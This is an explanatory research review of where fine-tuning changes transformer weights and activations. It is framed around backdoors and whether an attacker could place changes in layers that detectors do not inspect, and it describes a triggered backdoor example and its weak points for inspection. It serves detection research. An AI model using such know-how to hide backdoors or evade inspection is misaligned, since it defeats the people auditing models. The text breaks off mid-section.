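# Where in a neural network fine-tuning makes its changes, and whether an attacker can move them to evade detection

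## What does it mean to say that fine-tuning changes a layer?

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of general data. Developers use it to turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers questions, writes code or declines certain requests. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can also fine-tune it. Fine-tuning changes some parts of the network more than others. It can also be used to hide unwanted behaviour in a model, and some methods for finding such behaviour inspect only part of the network, so an attacker might try to make the changes somewhere else. Whether that works depends partly on what "change" means, and researchers use the word for at least three things.

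### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a dozen in small models and sixty or more in large ones. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to predict the next token. A layer's depth is its position in the stack, from early (near the input) to late (near the output).

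Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how the layers connect. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result:

x_ℓ = x_(ℓ−1) + f_ℓ(x_(ℓ−1))

Here x_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, and f_ℓ is that layer's computation. The running total, called the residual stream, equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by adding the negative of what is already there. Their detailed analysis covered toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but large models have the same additive structure.

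### Ways of fine-tuning

What a layer computes depends on a handful of weight matrices. In full fine-tuning, training may adjust every one of them. If W₀ is a matrix in the base model and W is the same matrix afterwards, the weight difference is

ΔW = W − W₀

A frozen layer is one whose weights the trainer holds fixed, so its weight difference is exactly zero.

Full fine-tuning of a large model needs a lot of memory, and many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. The method's original paper, *LoRA* (2021), started from the hypothesis that the update needed for a new task has low rank, meaning that it acts along only a few independent directions. LoRA keeps W₀ frozen and trains two thin matrices whose product serves as the update:

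ΔW = (α/r) · BA

If W₀ has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B is d_out × r and A is r × d_in, where the rank r is small. The constant α sets the scale of the update. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA with a rank of 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *AILoRA* (2025) describes the usual initialization, in which B is all zeros and A is random, so that ΔW is zero before training starts. After training, ΔW can be added to the base weights, as *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) notes, and the model then runs no slower than before. A merged LoRA model has matrices of the same shapes as a fully fine-tuned one, and an inspector who has the base model can compute ΔW for either one by subtraction. The user chooses which matrices to update, and the rest stay frozen.

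The choice of training signal is separate from the choice of which weights to train, so each of the following signals can be used with full fine-tuning or LoRA. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second rates highly. Other kinds of reinforcement learning use an automatic check as the reward, such as whether a program passes its tests.

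### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour (the payload) that appears only when the input contains a particular cue (the trigger). *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. A small model is trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, however, the question begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agrees with the user's mistake. The trained model answers correctly unless the question begins with that phrase.

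Two rates measure how well such an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and it is close to 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model answers correctly, and it is about 0.88 in Khilar's models. An attacker needs both rates to stay high, even when moving the backdoor into unusual layers, since an owner would notice if the model got worse at its ordinary task.

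### Weight change

The most direct meaning of "this layer changed" is that its numbers are different. A common measure is the relative weight change. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, compute it over all the matrices i in a layer:

relative weight change = √(Σ‖ΔW_i‖²) / √(Σ‖W₀,i‖²)

The relative change in the weights is written ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, where the bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

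Variants of this measure can disagree. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does not divide the change by the size of the layer's weights, and it counts only the four attention matrices, so it would miss a change confined to the MLPs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) reports each layer's share of the total squared change. In its 64-layer model, an even spread would give every layer 1.56%. A layer with large weights can have a large absolute change but a small relative one. Because layers differ in the size of their weights, the choice of denominator can alter how the measured change varies with depth.

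Another measure is the share of weights that changed, or the number of nonzero entries in ΔW divided by the total number of entries. It ignores the size of each change, so a training run that changes every entry by a millionth scores 100%, while a large edit to a single row scores close to 0%.

All of these need only the two sets of weights. Nobody has to run either model.

### Representation change

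The second meaning concerns activations, the vectors that the model produces as it runs. The experimenter feeds the same inputs to the base model and the fine-tuned one and compares the stream at a given depth. If h₀ and h are the two vectors for one input, the simplest measures are:

relative drift = ‖h − h₀‖ / ‖h₀‖

cosine distance = 1 − (h · h₀) / (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖)

Drift measures any change in the vector, whereas cosine distance measures only a change in direction and is zero if fine-tuning has only stretched the vector. The experimenter averages either measure over many inputs.

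Two further measures compare whole sets of activations. For the Procrustes distance, as Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, defines it, one stacks the activations for n inputs into a matrix X for the base model and Y for the fine-tuned model. One subtracts the mean from each, scales both to norm 1, and looks for the rotation or reflection R* that brings Y as close to X as possible. What remains is the distance:

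Procrustes distance = ‖X − YR*‖

It runs from 0, when the two sets match up to a rotation, to √2, when they have essentially nothing in common.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works from similarities between inputs. For each model one builds an n × n table, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, whose entries give the similarity of every pair of inputs inside that model. After centring the tables to K̃ and L̃,

CKA = tr(K̃L̃) / √(tr(K̃²) · tr(L̃²))

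where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, with 1 for perfect agreement. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) points out that neither rotation nor uniform scaling affects it. As a measure of change, researchers use 1 − CKA.

Ignoring rotations is right when comparing two unrelated networks because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, rotating the entire stream along with every matrix that touches it would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. A fine-tuned model, though, starts from the base model's axes. If fine-tuning rotates the stream at layer 5 and leaves layer 6 alone, layer 6 receives input unlike any it was trained on, but CKA shows no change. Centring can also hide changes. If fine-tuning adds one constant vector to every activation, drift includes it, but Procrustes distance and CKA subtract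 it out first. Billa also cites Davari and colleagues, who showed that CKA values can be changed without much effect on what the network does, and therefore computes both CKA and Procrustes distance.

### Causal importance

To find out whether a layer's change contributes to the new behaviour, which neither measure so far shows, an experimenter has to intervene on the weights. One test is to put the base weights back into one layer of the fine-tuned model and run it again. If a backdoor's attack success rate falls from near 1.00 to near zero, the change in that layer was necessary. The opposite test is to put the fine-tuned layer into the base model. If the behaviour then appears, the change in that layer was sufficient.

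Zheng and colleagues found that some layers can account for much more of a change in behaviour than others, even when the weights change by similar amounts. They trained versions of a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on competitive programming. They rewarded one version using only small tests, which let slow programs through, and another using the full set. The weights of the two resulting models differed by nearly the same amount in every layer from 2 to 63. The team then built hybrids, taking some layers from one model and the rest from the other, and counted how often the hybrids' programs ran out of time. Exchanging the first sixteen layers or the last sixteen made almost no difference. The middle thirty-two accounted for the whole shift in behaviour, and layers 24 to 31, an eighth of the network, accounted for about half of it. An inspector who saw only the weight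 differences would have had little reason to single out those eight layers.

One weakness of swap tests is that they need two models that clearly differ on whatever the experimenter measures. When Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between a base model and its SFT version, accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark moved by only 0.001 to 0.003. They see a consistent pattern in these shifts across models and datasets, but each shift is so small that it would be unwise to rely on them heavily.

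Redundancy is a harder problem, because if two groups of layers can each produce the behaviour, restoring one changes nothing, and that group wrongly appears idle in the test. Something like this happens in Khilar's backdoored models. In a 32-layer network, no window of four consecutive layers was necessary to the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were. When Khilar restored all the weights in which the trigger had left a readable trace, the attack success rate was still 0.97, so the backdoor produced the trace but did not depend on it.

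Other tests measure how much the fine-tuned model relies on a component. In activation patching, the experimenter leaves the weights alone and replaces a component's activations with those from a corrupted input, such as a film review with the emotional words masked. If performance collapses, the component matters for the task. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, used a fast approximation to this method on four fully fine-tuned models and checked the results with real patching. How much a layer changed was only weakly correlated with how much it mattered, and the layers that changed most were often not the ones that mattered most. Some of this mismatch is expected, because a component may be indispensable but already good at its job from pre-training, in which case fine-tuning doesn't need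 to change it. Restoring base weights tests the effect of the change itself, which is usually more relevant when investigating a backdoor.

### A four-layer example

Even in a very simple network, the amount fine-tuning changes a layer's weights can differ from the amount it changes the layer's representations. Suppose a transformer has four layers and a residual stream of length 1 at every depth. Suppose also that fine-tuning a layer by some amount makes that layer add a disturbance of the same size to the stream, and that later layers pass the disturbance on unaltered.

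Suppose every layer changes by 0.1, and the changes point in independent directions. In a space of thousands of dimensions, independent directions are almost exactly perpendicular, so the changes add up by Pythagoras's theorem. After n layers the total drift is √(n × 0.1²), or 0.1 × √n. The contrasting case is a network in which the entire change happens in a single layer.

| What fine-tuning changes | Weight change, layers 1 to 4 | Drift after layers 1 to 4 |
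|---|---|---|
| Every layer, by 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20 |
| Only layer 1, by 0.2 | 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Only layer 4, by 0.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0.20 |

In all three rows, the total weight change (the square root of the summed squares) is 0.2, and so is the drift at the end. In the top row, the weights changed evenly across layers, but the drift doubled from the first layer to the last because the stream accumulates each layer's change. In the middle row, only the first layer changed, and the activations leaving the three frozen layers after it have drifted as much as those leaving the first. The bottom row has the opposite pattern of weight changes and the same final drift.

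The example rests on assumptions that real networks break. Disturbances may line up, in which case four of 0.1 add up to 0.4, or they may partly cancel. The stream usually grows longer with depth, which makes an early disturbance smaller in proportion. Equal weight changes can also cause unequal disturbances, since a change in a direction that the inputs never use has no effect. The weakest assumption is that later layers pass everything on unaltered. Every layer computes its output from the stream, so even a layer with frozen weights adds something different when its input changes, and it may amplify or damp an early disturbance. Subtracting the squares of neighbouring drifts therefore recovers each layer's contribution in the toy network but not in a real one.

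Measurements by Peng and colleagues show the same divergence at full scale. They compared two LoRA-trained versions of one 28-layer model. In the version that learned from ordinary problems and solutions, the relative weight change was nearly flat, between 0.46% and 0.58% in every layer. The activation drift, measured at the last token of the prompt, rose from 6% after the first layer to 142% after the twenty-sixth. (Drift above 100% means that the difference between the two vectors is longer than the original vector.) This is a 24-fold rise, whereas perpendicular disturbances of equal size would have produced about a fivefold rise. Either the disturbances pointed largely the same way or later layers magnified those that reached them; the measurement does not distinguish between these explanations. The other version learned from explicit statements of theorems. In every layer, its weights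 had changed more but its activations had drifted less, with an average drift of 28% compared with 87% in the first version. These results cover only one model and one set of prompts, but they are enough to rule out inferring either quantity from the other.

### Depth asymmetry

A plot of the amount of change against depth is a depth profile. Depth asymmetry is a difference between early and late layers in the amount or the kind of change. Billa turns it into a single number by measuring representation change at seven depths and fitting a straight line,

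Δ(d) = αd + β

where d runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. A positive slope α means that change grows towards the output.

The same fit works for weight change, and the two slopes can differ. With the four layers of the toy network at depths 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, equal weight change in every layer gives a weight slope of zero and a drift slope of about +0.13. When only layer 1 changes, the weight slope is −0.24 and the drift slope is zero, so weight change can vary strongly with depth while activation drift does not vary at all. Billa reports that representation change rose towards the output in 189 of 190 ordinary fine-tuning runs, but that result alone does not establish which layers' weights changed most, and an attacker chooses which weights to train or freeze.

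## Where in the network do the changes from full fine-tuning fall?

Most researchers who have compared a fully fine-tuned model with its base model found the largest changes in the layers nearest the output. This pattern was first seen in the activations of small models, and later in the weights of much larger ones. It has exceptions, and a layer that changes a lot may matter little to the new behaviour.

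### The BERT studies

BERT, which Google released in 2018, turns each token of a passage into a vector, rather than writing text as the models behind chatbots do. A small extra output layer then uses the vectors for a particular task. Developers usually fine-tuned the whole model for each task, which made BERT convenient for studying what fine-tuning does.

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned twelve-layer BERT on three tasks: MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), SQuAD (finding the words in a passage that answer a question) and dependency parsing (working out which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which others). They compared each tuned model with the original using representational similarity analysis, a method related to CKA. They took 5,000 tokens, computed the similarity between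 every pair of token representations within each model, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means that fine-tuning did not change the pattern of similarities.

The layers nearest the input barely changed on any task, but the changes reached further down for some tasks than for others. After training on MNLI, even the second-to-last layer had a similarity of 0.84 to the original. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and diverged steeply above it. Training on dependency parsing changed most of the network, from layer 4 or 5 onwards.

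Merchant and colleagues also tested how many layers needed to change. They froze the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and the first few layers, trained the rest, and repeated this with more layers frozen each time. On MNLI, accuracy dropped little until they froze the last two layers as well. On SQuAD, performance dropped clearly once three or fewer layers were trained, and parsing performance dropped with even fewer layers frozen.

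Earlier layers can also learn much of what these tasks require, although the late layers changed most when the team fine-tuned the complete network. When the team removed the upper layers and fine-tuned the rest, the first six layers came close to the full model's scores on MNLI and SQuAD, but parsing needed more layers.

The measured change also depended on the input text. On inputs like those in the fine-tuning data, the tuned models differed much more from the original than they did on sentences from Wikipedia. Anyone who compares two models on general text may therefore miss changes that appear only on particular inputs, of which a backdoor trigger is an extreme case.

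When a model is fine-tuned for a task such as tagging parts of speech, the vectors for nouns form one cluster and those for verbs another. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) measured the distances between such clusters at each layer and correlated them with the distances in the original model. Higher layers changed more than lower ones, but even in those layers the correlation stayed above 0.5, so fine-tuning had kept much of the original arrangement. The clusters themselves moved much further in the late layers. In a two-dimensional projection, their movements spanned about 4 by 6 units at layer 2 and about 25 by 20 at layer 12.

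Both BERT studies measured activations. Late activations can drift most even when every layer's weights change equally, as in the four-layer example earlier, so these results don't show where the weights changed. Zhou and Srikumar wrote that they could not explain the pattern and that someone would have to examine the parameters.

### Weight change in larger models

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,070 models fine-tuned from twelve base models, each with about 7 billion parameters. The ten training datasets covered general instructions, code, mathematics and older language-processing tasks. Most runs used only 1,000 examples, and some used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. The raw size of the weight change was larger in layers closer to the output.

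Zhao and colleagues found a similar profile in OLMo2-13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The change in the attention matrices was about 0.05 in the early layers, began to climb after the midpoint, and passed 0.10 in the last layer. The early layers therefore changed about half as much as the last one.

Other training data can produce more uneven changes. In *NormTune*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on worked solutions to hard reasoning problems. They added up the absolute changes to all the entries in each layer's attention and MLP matrices, and the total for the most-changed layer was about six times that for the least-changed one. This ratio doesn't show which end of the network changed more. On the same data, LoRA fell furthest short of full fine-tuning in the early layers, so full fine-tuning must have changed those layers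 substantially.

It is hard to tell how different these profiles would look if each layer's change were divided by the size of its weights. If the late layers of OLMo2-13B had weights twice as large as the early ones, this would nearly flatten the J. Two studies measure relative change, and their results disagree. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small transformer that predicts the orbits of planets and similar bodies changed the weights in blocks 0 to 4 by less than 2% of their size and those in blocks 5 to 10 by more than 10%. Larger late weights cannot explain that difference. Peng and colleagues found only mild differences between the layers of their 28-layer language model. In the version that learned from theorems, the relative change rose from 0.50% in the first layer to about 0.65% in the last third of the network. But Peng and colleagues used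 LoRA, and the orbit model is not a language model, so neither result settles how relative change varies across the layers of a large language model after full fine-tuning.

### A new language: changes in the embeddings

A profile of the changes from the first layer to the last leaves out the embedding matrix, which holds the starting vector for each token, and the output matrix, which comes after the last layer. These two matrices can change more than anything between them when the training data are in a language the model can barely use.

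In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B in two stages, though their abstract names a different model, Qwen3-4B, for the layer analysis. The first stage continued pre-training on 200,000 Tibetan texts, and the second was supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 examples, mostly instructions and translations into Tibetan. They then computed the norm of the weight difference for each of 435 components. After the first stage, the median was 0.89 and the maximum was 28.6. The embedding and output matrices had changed most, followed by some of the MLP matrices in layers 21 to 23.

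Some of this comes from the metric, because an absolute norm grows with the number of entries. The embedding matrix of Qwen2.5-3B has a row for each of about 150,000 tokens, so it is about fourteen times as large as one of those MLP matrices. If every entry in both had changed by the same amount, the norm of the change would be 3.7 times as large for the embedding matrix (the square root of fourteen). Qwen2.5-3B also uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the two largest changes are probably a single change counted twice.

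Even so, Chen and colleagues plausibly interpret the result as a sign that learning Tibetan required large changes to the vectors for Tibetan tokens. Most of the movement came from the continued pre-training, which produced a mean change of 2.29, while the second stage added 0.36. The case is therefore better evidence about teaching a model a language than about ordinary fine-tuning.

The result for the MLP matrices is also an exception to the usual pattern. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so layers 21 to 23 are a little over 60% of the way through the network. In the second stage, the MLP matrices that changed most were in layers 24 to 26, still some way from the output. Chen and colleagues ranked individual matrices, which can reveal a peak like this that a total for each layer might hide.

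### Representation change

Li, Sen and colleagues measured activations in four fully fine-tuned models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. Their six datasets covered sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation. For every model and dataset, CKA similarity to the base model dropped most in about the last tenth of the layers, where it fell to roughly 0.7 to 0.9.

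Zhao and colleagues saw the same late drop when they compared the published base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-32B, which has 64 layers. CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The distance the average activation had moved was below 1 for most of the network and exceeded 12 by the end, with nearly all of the increase in the last five layers.

The jump from 1 to 12 probably exaggerates the difference. In both base and tuned OLMo2 models, activations become much larger in roughly the last fifth of the layers, so the same proportional change produces a larger distance there. CKA does not have this problem.

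CKA may have the opposite weakness and make the change look more sudden than it was. If fine-tuning mainly rotates or shifts the activations in the early and middle layers, CKA will stay near 1 there. Peng and colleagues used measurements that do include such changes, and found that drift built up steadily from the first layers onwards.

Another way to follow the change through the network is to apply the model's output matrix to the activations at each layer, as though that layer were the last, and check whether the correct answer comes out. Li, Sen and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved the results mostly in the later layers. The early layers did poorly on this test in both the base and the tuned models, partly because the output matrix fits the activations of the last layer and can fail to decode useful information in earlier ones. A change that starts in an early layer may therefore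 show up in this test only near the end of the network.

In OLMo2-13B, layers with larger weight changes had less similar activations, with a correlation of −0.79 between weight change and cosine similarity. This does not establish that the late weight changes caused the late representation changes, because any two quantities that both grow with depth will correlate across layers. Zhao and colleagues also took the weight changes from a separate fine-tuning run on a different dataset, so the correlation cannot show that a given layer's weight change produced the activation change measured there.

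The amount of change also varies a lot between models. Li, Sen and colleagues compared how each attention head distributed its attention over the tokens before and after fine-tuning. The average change, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (which is zero for identical distributions), was roughly 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and between 0 and 1 in Llama-2-7B. They attribute the gap to model size, since a larger model may already have most of the features a task needs. But the larger model was trained for fewer passes through the data, which would also reduce the change.

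### Large changes and important changes

Harada and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed weights most near the output. At each depth, they also correlated the size of the weight change with the gain in benchmark accuracy across their fine-tuned models. This correlation was highest about 60% of the way through the network, and it was clear at that depth in each of the base models they analysed. This suggests that the largest weight difference may not be the best place for an inspector to start. Weight changes in the middle layers were also the most similar across base models.

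Larger changes in the middle layers predict greater improvements in accuracy, but they may not cause them. A dataset that suits a model might produce both. Harada and colleagues found that the choice of data mattered a great deal. Fine-tuning on text that the base model could already predict well led to larger gains, while one group of datasets made performance worse on most benchmarks.

Li, Sen and colleagues looked for causes more directly, using their fast approximation to activation patching to score each connection between components, such as attention heads and MLPs. They kept the 400 highest-scoring connections for each task. When they actually patched those connections, performance fell by 79% to 86%. Patching 400 random connections cut it by 44% to 67%, so much of the damage would have come from disturbing any 400 connections. Patching the top-scoring connections still did more harm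 in every case, by 13 to 38 percentage points.

The important components were concentrated in relatively few layers. Li, Sen and colleagues summarized this with a normalized entropy:

H = −(Σ p_ℓ log p_ℓ) / log L

Here p_ℓ is layer ℓ's share of the total importance and L is the number of layers. H is 1 if all layers matter equally and 0 if only one matters. For importance, H ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. In a 32-layer model, that is equivalent to spreading importance evenly over 4 layers at the low end and 13 at the high end. Changes in attention patterns were spread more evenly.

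Li, Sen and colleagues also tested the effect of the changes themselves, which importance scores do not isolate. Fine-tuning on one task often made the models worse at another. The researchers found the components that were important to both tasks, froze them, and repeated the fine-tuning on the first task. In all nine combinations of model and tasks that they report, performance on the second task was between 2% and 84% better than after ordinary full fine-tuning, so changes to the shared components had caused part of the damage.

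Zhao and colleagues' layer swaps had tiny effects, but they weakly favour the middle of the network. In OLMo2-13B, swapping the first or last fifth of the layers slightly lowered accuracy, while swapping middle layers slightly raised it. A LoRA experiment on OLMo2-7B gives stronger evidence. Training only one fifth of the layers, away from both ends, gave 37.5% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28% for training all of them.

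The mathematics study by Peng and colleagues suggests that the size of a change, whether measured as weight change or drift, is a poor guide to its importance. Of the two models, the one trained on theorems had more weight change but less drift. More drift also did not go with more learning. In the paper's tests of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on ordinary solutions lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 30.6% to 23.4%, while training on theorems raised it to 39.4%. Both models were trained with LoRA, and the internal measurements cover a single checkpoint, but a large change can be harmful or irrelevant whatever the training method.

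### Conclusions for each measure

Full fine-tuning tends to change weights more near the output, but the difference is moderate, at least in raw size. The increase usually starts around the middle of the network, and no study here found early layers that full fine-tuning had left unchanged. For large language models, it is uncertain whether the tendency remains when the changes are divided by the size of the weights. Embeddings need to be examined separately, especially after training on a new language.

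The evidence for representations is stronger. The late layers changed most in BERT, in the four models studied by Li, Sen and colleagues, and in OLMo2-32B, and Billa found the same in a much larger set of runs. Where the change appears to begin depends on the measure. CKA falls mainly in the last tenth of the layers, whereas Harada and colleagues found that the number of independent directions in the activations began to rise about 60% of the way through the network.

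The layers that matter most for the fine-tuned behaviour are harder to locate reliably than the largest changes. The middle layers are the best guess for general instruction-following and mathematics, but the evidence is limited to correlations, very small effects in swap experiments and some LoRA experiments, and the important components differ between tasks. An inspector who reads only the last few layers will usually find the largest traces of ordinary fine-tuning, but may miss the layers that produce the behaviour.

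## Why do the layers near the output change most?

One common explanation is that the late layers are closest to the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), so they receive larger updates. The other is that a pretrained model's early layers hold general features that most tasks can reuse, while its late layers hold task-specific features that a new task has to change. The difference matters for detection because an attacker controls the training but usually starts from someone else's pretrained model.

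### Are gradients larger near the output?

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Backpropagation computes gradients from the output backwards. If g_ℓ is the gradient with respect to the residual stream after layer ℓ, then

g_(ℓ−1) = J_ℓᵀ g_ℓ

where J_ℓ, the layer's Jacobian, describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. If every Jacobian shrinks the gradient a little, the early layers receive the least.

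*LAARA* (2026) includes a lemma to this effect. It bounds the size of each Jacobian by βγ, where β limits the slope of the activation function and γ limits how far the weight matrix can stretch a vector. But the bound guarantees shrinkage only if βγ is at most 1, and γ can be any finite number. A transformer layer also passes its input straight through, which adds an identity matrix to its Jacobian. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes this term as a highway for gradients because it carries them back without shrinking them.

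Whether late layers get larger gradients depends largely on where the network normalizes its vectors (rescales them to a standard size). The original transformer and BERT normalize the stream after each addition (Post-LN). GPT-2 and most later language models normalize only the input to each attention or MLP part (Pre-LN). *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) reports that, before training, gradients grew with depth in a Post-LN model and were nearly equal across the layers of a Pre-LN model. Shleifer, Weston and Ott found in *NormFormer* (2021) that, early in pre-training, the early layers of a Pre-LN model received clearly larger gradients than the late ones.

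Larger and newer models show the same contrast. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) reports that the gradient norm in a 774-million-parameter Pre-LN model was 0.15 in the first layer and between 0.02 and 0.06 in the rest. In two Post-LN runs that had stopped improving, it was at most 0.000007 in the first 34 layers and 0.04 in the last. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), which covers models that pass their input through the same 24 layers several times, the Pre-LN gradient fell about eightfold from the first layer to the last. Closeness to the loss may therefore help explain the BERT results, but most current language models are more like the Pre-LN design.

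Those measurements come from pre-training, but gradients from fine-tuning data are not consistently larger in late layers either. *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2024) computed gradients for the attention matrices of ten language models. The early layers had larger gradients when the target was a bare answer, but gradients were similar at all depths when the target included detailed reasoning. A follow-up, *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that the pattern of gradient sizes across layers differed between model families but was fairly stable within each family. On one set of mathematics problems, gradients peaked in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 models, while a Llama 3.2 model had larger gradients in its early layers than a Qwen model of the same size. The task also matters. *GRASS*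 (Tian, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that layer 20 of the small model TinyLlama stood out on commonsense questions but less so on arithmetic.

A new output layer is an exception because it starts from random weights, which give it much larger gradients than the pretrained layers. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) notes this for image models. Among the pretrained layers of the paper's vision transformers, the embedding layer, at the input, had the largest gradients relative to its weights.

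### From gradients to updates

Even when gradients differ between layers, the updates may not. In plain gradient descent, an update is the gradient times the learning rate η, but developers usually fine-tune language models with AdamW, which divides by the gradient's recent size. Leaving out a few details, the update to a single weight is

Δw = −η · m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant. If all of a layer's gradients become a hundred times smaller, m and √v shrink together and the update stays about the same. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) summarizes the consequence: the size of an Adam update follows the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient.

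This weakens the simplest version of the explanation that late layers change most because they are closest to the loss, but layers can still take steps of different sizes. If successive gradients agree, m is nearly as large as √v and the weight moves by almost the full learning rate. If the gradients are noisy, they partly cancel in m and the weight moves less. Updates also shrink when gradients are so small that they are not much larger than ε. Even when steps are the same size, they are a larger relative change in a layer with smaller weights. The developer can also give the late layers a higher learning rate.

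A large gradient also doesn't guarantee that a layer is easy to train. *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier layers often had larger gradients once these were adjusted for the size of the layer's activations. These layers were harder to optimize because their activations varied very little in some of the directions needed for training.

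### Billa's 240 runs

Billa's April 2026 study is the most direct attempt to separate the two explanations. It covers 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models, from about 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most are transformers, but one is a recurrent network (RWKV) and one is a state-space model (Mamba), which process text in sequence without attention. For each run, Billa passed 290 fixed inputs through the model before and after fine-tuning, measured the Procrustes distance between the two sets of activations at depths of 10%, 25%, 40%, 60%, 75%, 90% and 100%, and fitted a straight line to the seven distances.

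All the training text came from Wikipedia, but the training objectives differed. Some runs continued ordinary language modelling, in which the model predicts the next word or a hidden one. Others used SimCSE, which trains a model to give similar vectors to two slightly altered copies of a sentence and different vectors to different sentences. Billa groups SimCSE with a related method, Barlow Twins, as contrastive objectives. None of the runs used instruction tuning or RLHF, the usual ways of making a chatbot, so the results may not apply to those methods.

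The main experiment had 38 combinations of model and objective, each trained in five ordinary ways. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs and close to zero (−0.03) in the other. The slopes stayed positive and changed little in larger models. For next-word prediction, they were between 0.18 and 0.22 in the OPT family and between 0.13 and 0.17 in the Pythia family, although the models above 1.4 billion parameters were trained with LoRA.

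Some of the 190 runs were set up in ways that favoured larger changes near the output. In 38 of them, the lower half of the layers was frozen. In another 38, which Billa calls standard, the learning rate fell by 5% with each layer towards the input, so the bottom layer's rate was 57% of the top layer's in a 12-layer model and 31% in a 24-layer model. The falling rates made little difference. For language modelling, a line fitted to the measurements has a slope of 0.257 with uniform rates and 0.265 under the standard condition for BERT-base, 0.523 and 0.513 for GPT-2 medium, and 0.126 and 0.131 for Pythia-160m.

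A positive slope also doesn't mean that the last layer changed most. When Pythia-160m was trained with SimCSE under the standard condition, the distance was 0.13 near the input, 1.18 at 40% depth and 0.57 at the output. The fitted slope was +0.418, even though the distance peaked in the middle of the network.

### Objective distance

The slopes were steeper when the new objective differed more from the pre-training objective. Billa measured this difference before any fine-tuning. For each objective, Billa ran the same text through the pretrained model and recorded the gradient of the loss with respect to the final layer's activations. The objective distance is the Procrustes distance between the new objective's gradients and the pre-training objective's gradients, so it is zero for the pre-training objective itself.

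Within each of nine models, Billa ranked the four or five objectives by distance and by slope. The two rankings were positively correlated in eight of the nine. In GPT-2 medium, the average slope was 0.47 for next-word prediction and 0.87 for SimCSE, the most distant objective. The correlations are rough because each model had so few objectives, and the nine models aren't fully independent because several share a design.

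Next-sentence prediction in BERT, where the model predicts whether one sentence follows another, had a steeper slope than its distance would suggest. BERT's existing output layer for this task answered "yes" for 88% of the inputs, although only half the pairs were real continuations. Nearly every example therefore produced a similar correction, and Billa thinks this consistent signal concentrated the change near the output. AdamW also takes larger steps when successive gradients point in similar directions.

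### The equal-step control

To test whether the slope comes from larger updates in the late layers, Billa retrained five of the models with updates of equal relative size. At every step, AdamW first proposes an update U for each layer. The procedure then keeps the direction of U but changes its length:

W_new = W_old + τ · (‖W_old‖ / ‖U‖) · U

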